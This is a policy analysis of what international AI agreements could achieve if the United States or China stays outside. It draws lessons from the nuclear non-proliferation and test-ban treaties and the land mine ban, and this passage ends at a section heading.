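# AI treaties without the United States or China: what an agreement can achieve when a leading AI power stays outside

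## Why a leading power outside an agreement differs from a small one

An international treaty binds only its parties, the states that ratify it, so other states remain free to do what it forbids. Researchers and governments have proposed many agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), from shared safety standards for products to a halt to developing the most capable systems. Developers in the United States and China build nearly all of those systems, and the two countries are therefore called the frontier powers. Either could become a holdout, a state that matters to an agreement but refuses to join it or later leaves.

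The usual comparison is with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They may keep their weapons, but they may not pass them on or help others build them. All other parties promise never to make or acquire such weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civil nuclear plants. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party, including the original five, undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), states had never before granted an international body that much control, and they agreed to it because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

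India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan tested weapons, and Israel has an arsenal that it neither confirms nor denies. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built a bomb. The treaty still held, and about 190 states belong to it. Several members that have the industry to build nuclear weapons, including Japan, Germany and Sweden, have not done so. India's arsenal changed the balance between India and its neighbours, but Sweden's decision not to build weapons kept most of its value. The holdouts also could not undo the bargain, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest arsenals, were parties from the start. China and France joined only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

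### Models and chips in late 2026

An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out some of the world's most capable AI developers. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI; the leading Chinese ones are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Both countries have several organisations near the frontier of AI capability, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Other countries are far behind. South Korea's science ministry credits American developers with 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers with 35 and South Korean developers with eight, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Private AI investment that year was almost $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves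 out much state-directed money.

How far apart the two powers are matters a good deal for any agreement that only one of them joins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a smallest gap of four months and a largest of 14. The yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) by a technique from exam design known as item response theory. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which captures how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual logistic form, a model of capability C should then score

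1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The statistician looks for the values of C, a and D that best fit all the observed scores together. A lag in months is normally the time since the American frontier reached the best Chinese model's current level.

Epoch's average covers models up to about the end of 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that the company publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter it. From a preliminary index score, the independent analyst scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, or about six months behind using fitted trend lines. On a rival index that gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks, scaling01 estimated a lag of under two months. These later figures are not Epoch's own. They also compare only models that outsiders can test, and scaling01 suspects that American laboratories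 have been holding back their strongest. About half a year is a reasonable working estimate.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is very narrow, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the vast majority of these chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China is trying to reproduce every step, but the group judges its progress to be slow.

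No state controls the whole chip supply chain, and three of its tightest bottlenecks are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which build no frontier models. In theory, these three could restrict supplies to either the United States or China. Restricting supplies to China would be much easier, because American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. Even then, the pressure depends on American policy, which can change. According to Brookings, the United States imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 and later reversed it.

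### What a leading holdout can do

A small state outside an AI agreement needs chips before it can do much damage, and members can refuse to sell them. Finke considers a non-party that starts far behind and then obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. That is little time, but the task is still one of policing sales. A frontier power already has the chips, the staff and the models, so members can't stop it this year by withholding anything. If the agreement exists to prevent a particular kind of system, that power can build the system by itself.

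A leading power that stays outside an agreement also influences companies, researchers and governments elsewhere. Economists know a similar effect from pollution control, where strict rules in one group of countries push polluting industry into another. With AI, firms lobby their governments against joining because they would bear costs that foreign competitors escape, and researchers move to where the work is still legal. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists both among the ways non-parties can weaken a coalition. A large country's absence also makes other governments less willing to join. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Australia stayed out until 2007, and Canada ratified only after some hesitation, because its neighbour and largest trading partner had refused. Israel, a much smaller power, put no comparable pressure on Canada by staying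 out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A leading power outside an agreement can also retaliate against its members, with leverage that no state outside the NPT ever had over the parties. In most treaties with strong enforcement, members threaten outsiders, but here the outsider may be supplying the members' processors. Brookings expects that even a joint industrial effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea could lead Washington to attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to apply pressure or threaten semiconductor tariffs. Japan's national project for robotics models, for example, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, all exposed to American jurisdiction. American firms in turn need European lithography and Korean memory, but Brookings advises against using that dependence as a weapon because doing so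 would invite the confrontation a sensible coalition wants to avoid.

### Barrett's kinds of collective problem

How much a missing power harms an agreement depends on the kind of problem the agreement addresses. The economist Scott Barrett classified these problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods. These are benefits, such as a stable climate, that no country can keep to itself and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. Every state is tempted to let others provide them, and no world government exists to make it contribute. The classification below follows Barrett's table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduced in an essay applying it to superintelligence.

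| Kind | What supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best effort, by a state or a group | Asteroid defence, new knowledge | Not usually |
| Weakest link | The state that does least | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless states only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of what all states do | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
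| Mutual restraint | States holding back from something | Nuclear non-proliferation, test bans | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Technical standards for cars or tankers | No, once enough states take part |

Single-best-effort goods, which one country can provide for everyone, are the easy case, as Barrett explains in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). If the country that benefits most gains more than the good costs, it will probably pay for the good whether or not others help, as happened when Americans developed the polio vaccines. If the cost is more than that country's gain but less than all countries' combined gains, everyone would be better off with the good, but no country will pay for it alone. AI Impacts puts the technical work of making superintelligence safe in the first group, provided that no race gets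 in the way. A frontier power might then fund that research without a treaty. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) also accepts that great powers might supply safety out of self-interest, but warns that uncoordinated moves could intensify the race. It adds that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities, which would leave countries without frontier models poorly placed to provide them if a leading power did not.

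A country's size affects how much its absence matters under some treaties but not others. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate, so their absence from a climate treaty is harmless. By contrast, any country where polio survives can spoil eradication for all, however small it is. Frontier AI shares features of both cases. Few states can build a dangerous system, so few need to join, but every one of those must, just as polio eradication must include every country where the virus survives.

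Anomaly argues that the framework in Barrett's book works best for outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial, and that Barrett stretches it to cases, such as bans on genetic enhancement, where people disagree about the benefit itself. The same criticism bears on AI. Payments or penalties may bring in a free rider, meaning a government that wants frontier AI slowed but hopes others will do the slowing. A government that thinks a slowdown is a mistake might also yield to a large enough penalty, but it would have no interest of its own in making the agreement work.

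### Four aims of an AI agreement

An agreement to stop a dangerous system from being built anywhere depends on mutual restraint, and it fails if either frontier power stays out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that one incautious project outside the agreement could cancel the caution of every member, because superintelligence that escapes control would endanger all countries alike. The measured gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how much delay a partial halt would bring. If the United States stopped and China did not, Chinese developers would catch up and then move ahead. Catching up might take longer than the half-year gap measured so far, because followers learn from leaders. For example, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about 11 months after its release. If China stopped and the United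 States did not, the frontier would advance as before, though American companies might feel less hurried. The MIRI team also argues that an agreement can work without every country, but in that argument both powers are early members.

The conclusion depends on the contested premise that a single system could do irreversible harm worldwide. If AI disasters are more likely to be serious but local, the risk grows with the number of reckless projects, and a halt covering half of them is worth having, much as the NPT was worth having without India.

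**Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.** Here the agreement needs restraint from suppliers, and the result depends on what the missing supplier does with its models. Publishing the weights defeats the aim, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, by Epoch AI's index, and Chinese developers publish many of the strongest. An agreement without China could slow the spread of general capability by a few months unless Chinese developers stopped publishing for reasons of their own. (A particular dangerous skill, such as help with weapons, may travel faster or slower than the average.)

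A holdout that keeps its models closed does less damage. It may even guard them without a treaty, because it does not want rivals to have them. In June 2026 the United States, under no treaty obligation, issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. But a non-party can drop such a policy at any time, and members would have no right to object.

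Safety standards for products are mostly a coordination problem, and they hold up best when a leading power stays outside. Barrett's example is civil aviation, where pilots and controllers follow common language rules because each gains from being understood. A standard becomes more valuable as more countries use it, and a developer that wants to sell in member countries has to meet their standards even if its own government hasn't signed the agreement. Brookings, though sharply critical of Europe's reliance on regulation, accepts that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies.

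A leading power's absence still weakens an agreement. A frontier power with a large home market can support a competing standard, as Europe and North America long did with television. Product rules also don't cover a model that its developer trains and uses only in-house, which is a large gap in protection against the gravest risks.

A shared record of AI failures is an aggregate effort, meaning that each report adds to what everyone knows, and members' reports keep their value when other countries send none. A leading power's absence therefore weakens the record without making it useless, but the loss is greater than a count of missing countries would suggest. New kinds of failure tend to appear first in the most capable systems, so losing reports from American developers would weaken the record more than losing those from twenty countries that only use AI.

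When an incident spreads across borders, which is rare, one country's failure to report it can endanger all the others. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Chinese authorities kept the disease secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. China was bound by the International Health Regulations, but these required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever, so it had no legal duty to report the new disease. Even with a frontier power's signature, an AI agreement would have the same gap if it required reports only of the kinds of failure its drafters had already seen.

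## Nuclear treaties with China, France or the United States outside

China and France refused two nuclear treaties while they were still catching up with the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States later failed to ratify a treaty it had promoted, and by then it had carried out more nuclear tests than any other country. An AI agreement without Washington would be much like that later treaty, because it would also lack the front-runner.

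### The 1963 ban on tests above ground

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It needed only their three ratifications and took effect two months later. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests unless fallout reaches another country. The negotiators had wanted to ban every test, but they could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. All three countries could therefore legally keep developing weapons, and most US nuclear tests took place underground after the treaty.

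China's objection to the treaty grew out of a broken Soviet promise. In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with technical data for making nuclear weapons. According to *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, an article in The China Quarterly, China said Moscow cancelled the deal unilaterally in June 1959. On 31 July 1963, six days after the three governments settled the text of the treaty, China denounced it as a fraud. It proposed instead the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, and a conference of heads of government to discuss it, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. When China exploded its first device, on 16 October 1964, the Chinese government (1964) argued again that the treaty protected the monopoly of three nuclear powers and restricted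 everyone else.

The complaint had some substance. The three signatories gave up atmospheric testing after more than 400 such explosions, when China had not yet held its first. Beijing also had reason to suspect that the treaty was a move against it. On 18 July 1963 the American negotiator Averell Harriman cabled from Moscow that Khrushchev could not get China to join and would try to isolate it by signing up as many other nations as possible, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Time reported that year that the State Department expected more than 100 signatures. In June 1966 China's party newspaper nevertheless ruled out joining under any circumstance, and China has never joined.

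France also refused to join the test ban, because it had exploded its first bomb only in 1960 and still wanted a hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle argued that the ban left the American and Soviet arsenals as dangerous as before.

After the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect, China and France, neither of which had joined, set off 69 atmospheric explosions. China carried out 23 tests, the last on 16 October 1980. France carried out 46 in the Pacific between July 1966 and September 1974, including a few safety trials. The treaty still achieved a great deal, because its three original parties had caused nearly all the fallout before it took effect and never tested in the atmosphere again.

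France and China never signed the treaty, but both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France refused to take part and went on testing, but in 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, and that December the court ruled that its public statements were legally binding. China promised in 1986 not to resume atmospheric tests, six years after its last one. It is hard to say how much the treaty hastened either decision. Both countries had learned to test underground by then, so, like the treaty's members, they could give up atmospheric tests and still develop new weapons.

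### The Non-Proliferation Treaty without China and France

To take effect, the NPT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states, so neither China nor France could delay it. It took effect in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature.

China's public case against the non-proliferation treaty was much the same as in 1963. Its press called the treaty another fraud, worked out between Washington and Moscow, that let the two superpowers go on building nuclear weapons while forbidding other countries to have any. Beijing did not yet hold China's seat at the United Nations, so it had no vote when the General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968. Ninety-five states voted in favour, and Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the non-proliferation of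 nuclear weapons* (1968), Albania had entirely adopted the Chinese view. Tanzania and Zambia had just signed an economic agreement with China. A holdout could win a few votes through such ties, but the superpowers could win many more, and the French note describes strong American and Soviet pressure on wavering delegations.

France abstained. Its delegate, Armand Bérard, told the Assembly that the real issue was nuclear disarmament, which the treaty did not bring about. He added that France, like others, did not want atomic weapons to spread and would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it". The nuclear powers noted the promise with satisfaction.

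**What the two outsiders exported.** France's record was mixed. In the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and to build power reactors in South Africa. Neither buyer belonged to the NPT. *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité* (Cabanel 1992), a report to the French Senate, attributes France's tighter controls to the attention these projects drew abroad. In September 1976 France set up a council of ministers under the president to supervise nuclear exports, and in 1978 it withdrew from the Pakistani project. France also belonged from the start to the London Club, a group of supplier countries that wrote common export guidelines after India's 1974 nuclear test. Other suppliers could therefore bargain with France over exports before it joined the treaty.

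The main gap concerned inspections. The United States wanted suppliers to sell sensitive equipment only to countries that opened all their nuclear plants to inspectors, including those built without foreign help. France refused until 1991. Cabanel explains that French governments feared strict conditions would push customers into uninspected nuclear cooperation with one another, or even with China. The treaty required inspection only of what a supplier exported, so France was arguably keeping its promise. The worry about China as an alternative supplier was reasonable, and it weakened French controls as long as China stayed outside the treaty.

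China did more damage. American intelligence agencies concluded that it helped Pakistan build the bomb in the early 1980s. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, later wrote that China had given Pakistan a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. China has denied helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. In 2004 inspectors in Libya, a customer of Khan's smuggling network, recovered warhead drawings that experts traced to a Chinese design of the 1960s. China also agreed in 1983 to build a reactor in Algeria, which outsiders discovered only in 1991. If China had been a party to the treaty, the transfer to Pakistan would have broken the treaty's central rule.

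By 10 July 1968 the treaty had 62 signatures, and the French foreign ministry noted that none came from a non-nuclear state advanced enough to make a bomb quickly. Such states joined later, while China and France were still outside, with West Germany and Italy ratifying in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Moscow regarded West Germany's accession as the treaty's chief goal. By June 1991 more than 140 states had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

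After the Gulf War, the spread of nuclear weapons became an urgent subject because Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a party to the treaty. On 3 June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced that France would join, as part of a wider arms control plan. Cabanel calls the decision an essentially political gesture, since French law already followed most of the treaty's rules. France's decision left China as the only major nuclear power outside. South Africa signed in July, and China announced its accession in August and ratified in March 1992. France formally acceded on 3 August 1992. China's motives are less well documented. At the time, it was trying to repair its standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and members of the US Congress were threatening its trade privileges, partly over its weapons exports.

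Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of China or France. Both had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so they could keep their arsenals and join with the same rights as the superpowers. Neither gave up any warheads, and both continued testing until 1996.

China's accession did not immediately end its exports to Pakistan either. In 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Under American pressure, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear plants closed to inspectors. As a party, China had obligations that Washington could cite, though the American threat of sanctions probably influenced it more.

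Cabanel questioned how much of the restraint the treaty caused. He thought changes in the nuclear market did more to slow the spread of weapons, and the end of the Cold War did more to reduce the superpowers' arsenals. The old dispute over disarmament has continued since both accessions. The members' latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

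### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and its 44 names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and 71 states signed it two weeks later, on the first day it was open for signature. Tonga signed and ratified it on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. In total, 179 states have now ratified it, but its ban on testing still binds none of them.

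Article XIV has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from taking effect. The treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of those ratifications are missing, The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia has revoked its ratification, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Any one of the nine can block the treaty, as could any other listed state that revoked its ratification.

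| Treaty | Ratifications needed to take effect | Time from signature to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 named states | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 named states and any 40 others | 20 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in effect after 30 years |

The rule was deliberate, because Britain, Russia and China, among others, did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected that the rule put pressure on a sovereign country to accept a treaty it opposed, and blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The rule did not bring India in, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998.

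A state can have good reasons to insist that its rivals ratify before a treaty takes effect, because it doesn't want to be bound while they stay free. But this treaty already has another protection against that. Under Article IX, a member can leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests (Peace and Health Blog, 2026), so a state that saw a rival resume testing could withdraw. The requirement of 44 ratifications added little to this safeguard and has kept the treaty from taking effect. Members cannot easily change the requirement, because the treaty can be amended only once it is in effect. They have held 14 conferences on speeding up ratification. A joint declaration published by Japan's Foreign Ministry regrets "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the missing states.

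The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret explosions and that American laboratories could vouch for ageing warheads without testing them. Supporters answered that the United States had far more test data than any other country and would lose least from a ban.

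China signed the nuclear test ban treaty on the same day as the United States, eight weeks after China's last test. It has said ever since that it supports the treaty, but it has not ratified it. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. That would at least mean none of them had to go first.

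Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 without waiting for the United States. President Vladimir Putin revoked the ratification in 2023 to match the status of the United States, whose government had said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Russia was also at war in Ukraine and had other reasons to send nuclear signals, so the American example may have been more a pretext than a cause, but American ratification would have removed that pretext. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does.

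### What the treaty delivers without being in effect

The signatories did not wait for Article XIV before they built the means of verification. In November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, and its staff have spent almost 30 years assembling a worldwide monitoring system. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 stations had met the technical standards for operation, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). (CTBTO is the name of the organisation that will formally exist once the treaty takes effect.)

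Most of the stations are seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground. Others use underwater microphones, detect sound too low for humans to hear, or filter the air for radioactive particles and gases. Earthquakes and explosions shake the ground in different patterns, and a leak of radioactive xenon can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. States not bound by the treaty help run the system. In 2025 the staff certified a low-frequency sound station in China and renewed the certification of a radionuclide station in the United States.

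North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 were the system's hardest trial, and the seismic stations recorded all of them. The first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton and came when the network was still incomplete, but 22 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a release from North Korea. The May 2009 test produced a clear seismic signal, but the stations found no radioactive trace. A Japanese station detected xenon from the February 2013 test, but only 55 days later. Detection did not stop North Korea from testing, but it prevented the country from testing in secret and gave other governments common evidence when they imposed sanctions.

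The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets members send inspectors to a site when monitoring data are ambiguous, but only after the treaty takes effect. Its commission trains inspectors and planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, but nobody can yet order a real inspection. Inspections would be most useful for investigating suspected small explosions, the kind that most worried the senators who opposed the treaty in 1999.

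Testing has nearly stopped as well. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, counts 2,055 nuclear tests since 1945, 1,030 of them by the United States. Fewer than a dozen have taken place since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed it. North Korea carried out the last known nuclear test on 3 September 2017. In January 2026 the pause became the longest since testing began in 1945, and in September it passed nine years.

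The test-ban treaty is only part of the reason nuclear testing stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before anyone signed. France announced a pause in April 1992, broke it in 1995 with a last series of tests, and stopped for good in January 1996. The nuclear powers already had most of what they wanted from testing, and supercomputers and laboratory experiments could replace some of it. The treaty probably made the pause harder to abandon, because any government that tests now breaks a ban that nearly every state has endorsed, and does so within range of a network built to detect tests.

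### Threats to resume testing, 2025 to 2026

The pause in testing came under strain in late 2025. On 30 October President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both deny it. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the order was unclear because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American warheads, and some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify it. A week after Trump's announcement, Putin ordered preparations for Russian tests, but his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia would resume testing only if Washington did so first.

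In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviewed specialists who expected full American nuclear tests to backfire. They thought other countries would follow, and that those that had tested less would learn more from each new test. By Lendon's count, China has carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,030, so China would have the most to gain of the three large powers. In Moscow, Floyd told Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov that no state had an interest in an unrestrained return to testing.

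The accusations against China involve a known weakness of seismic monitoring. In a technique called decoupling, a country sets off a small explosion inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock so that distant stations record a much weaker signal or none. The United States has published data on an event at Lop Nor, China's test site, that it thinks may have been a nuclear test, according to TSN's *В США начались внезапные ядерные испытания*. China says that it keeps to its moratorium. Neither side can settle the argument without on-site inspections.

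On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear security agency set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the country's ability to detect such tests. The experiment involved no nuclear explosion, and the agency measured its effects with seismometers and other sensors. Trevithick (2026) connects it with the allegations about China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. By early October Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive testing, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, and no country had announced a test.

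### How far the nuclear record carries over to AI

The NPT is weak evidence that an AI agreement could do without Washington or Beijing, because the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it from the start. If the Soviet Union had refused to join, West Germany would have had far less reason to accept inspections, since Soviet pressure was one of the main reasons it joined. An AI treaty without a leading AI power would lack one of the governments able to apply such pressure, and no nuclear treaty has succeeded with such a government missing.

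The Partial Test Ban Treaty has the same problem. The three countries that drafted it also gave up tests they could replace by testing underground. A halt to training more capable models would offer no such substitute, but a narrower AI rule might. If developers could do the same work in a safer way, a frontier power would lose little by joining, and an outsider would lose little by copying the members, as France and China eventually did with the test ban.

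The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a better guide because the front-runner, the United States, is outside it. The treaty's record suggests that members can build a verification system before holdouts join, and that holdouts may even host some of the equipment. Members of an AI agreement could likewise fund shared testing laboratories or an incident database before any frontier power ratified. But the United States has an unusual incentive to maintain its pause on nuclear testing. After 1,030 tests it has little to learn from another, and a general resumption would help its rivals. An AI company that stops training models, by contrast, gives up its next product. The nearest AI equivalent is restraint that a frontier power already finds useful, such as keeping models with dangerous skills away from foreign users. An agreement could try to make that restraint an established norm.

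The greatest difficulty is that AI develops and spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. China stayed outside the NPT for 22 years and helped Pakistan's nuclear program during that time. Twenty-two years before 2026, neural networks were a minor branch of AI research. Chinese models now trail American ones by roughly half a year, so a frontier power that stayed outside an AI treaty for even two or three years could go through several generations of systems. Its exports would also spread faster, since anyone can download an open-weight model on the day it is released, while the Chinese warhead design took about two decades to reach Libya through Pakistan.

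The long wait was political, since governments ratified fairly quickly once they wanted to. France announced its decision about three months after the Gulf War ended and completed its accession 14 months later, and China took about seven months from announcement to ratification. A grave AI accident could change a government's mind as fast as Iraq's weapons programme helped to change France's, but an agreement meant to prevent that accident would come too late.

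Drafters can avoid the mistake made in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot take effect until every state on a fixed list has ratified it. If an AI treaty names the United States and China among the states that must ratify, either one can stop it from binding the others, and 30 years of near-universal support may not be enough to bring it into force. If the treaty takes effect with a modest number of members, they can begin work at once on reporting, shared standards and inspections. Limits that would be pointless or costly without the United States and China could go in a separate chapter that takes effect only when both have joined. Members would then know from the start which duties they had accepted without those two countries.

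## Land mines and autonomous weapons: bans without the largest military powers

The United States, Russia and China refused to join the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel land mines and remain outside it, but other governments went ahead without them. Those governments are now arguing over whether to do the same for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike.

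### How the mine ban left the consensus forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it, and it can stay active for decades after the soldiers who laid it have left. In the mid-1990s governments tried to limit these weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a rule. In May 1996 they agreed that antipersonnel mines must be detectable, and that armies must fence and mark minefields unless the mines destroy themselves. States could delay some of these duties for nine years. The Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, had wanted a complete ban.

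In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated. Governments that favoured a ban drafted it among themselves, and at the final talks in Oslo a two-thirds majority could settle any dispute. The United States took part and asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep the antipersonnel mines it packs together with anti-tank mines, and a delay before parts of the ban applied. The other governments refused, the American delegation withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted a text without exceptions.

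In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Ratification by any 40 states was enough to bring it into force, so no holdout could delay it the way nine states have delayed the nuclear test ban by not ratifying. It took effect in March 1999. Like the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and both Koreas stayed out. Most of them wanted to keep the option of mining their long or disputed borders.

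Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly report. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. About a dozen still do or reserve the right to, and almost all of them are outside the treaty. Legal trade in the mines between states has nearly disappeared. Russia still holds an estimated 26 million mines, by far the largest stock.

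Landmine Monitor recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, counting people killed or injured by mines and by other explosives left over from war. These figures miss many victims in places where nobody keeps records. By 2024 the recorded total had risen to at least 6,279 for the year, or about 17 a day. Roughly nine in ten of the victims whose status was known were civilians. Myanmar and Syria, neither then a party to the treaty, had the most casualties. Armed groups, which no treaty between states binds directly, also make many of the mines now in use. The treaty helped a lot in countries that had joined and whose wars had ended, but it did much less for people living through a war in a country outside it.

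### American policy from Clinton to Trump

The United States never joined, but it didn't ignore the treaty either. Its rules on mines have changed with almost every president.

| Year | President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Aim to join by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush | Drop that aim; give up mines that stay active indefinitely, but keep self-destructing ones |
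| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean peninsula and no new production |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Restore the limits of 2014 |
| 2024 | Biden | Send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | The defence secretary orders the Pentagon to drop the limits of 2022 |

American practice changed less than the policy. US forces scattered mines widely in the Gulf War of 1991, but in the next three decades their only recorded use of antipersonnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992 and making them in 1997, and it became the world's largest funder of mine clearance. In November 2024 President Biden broke the 32-year pause on exports by approving mines for Ukraine, which was fighting a Russian invasion. Ukraine had promised under the treaty never to acquire such weapons,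 so a country outside the treaty helped a member violate it.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

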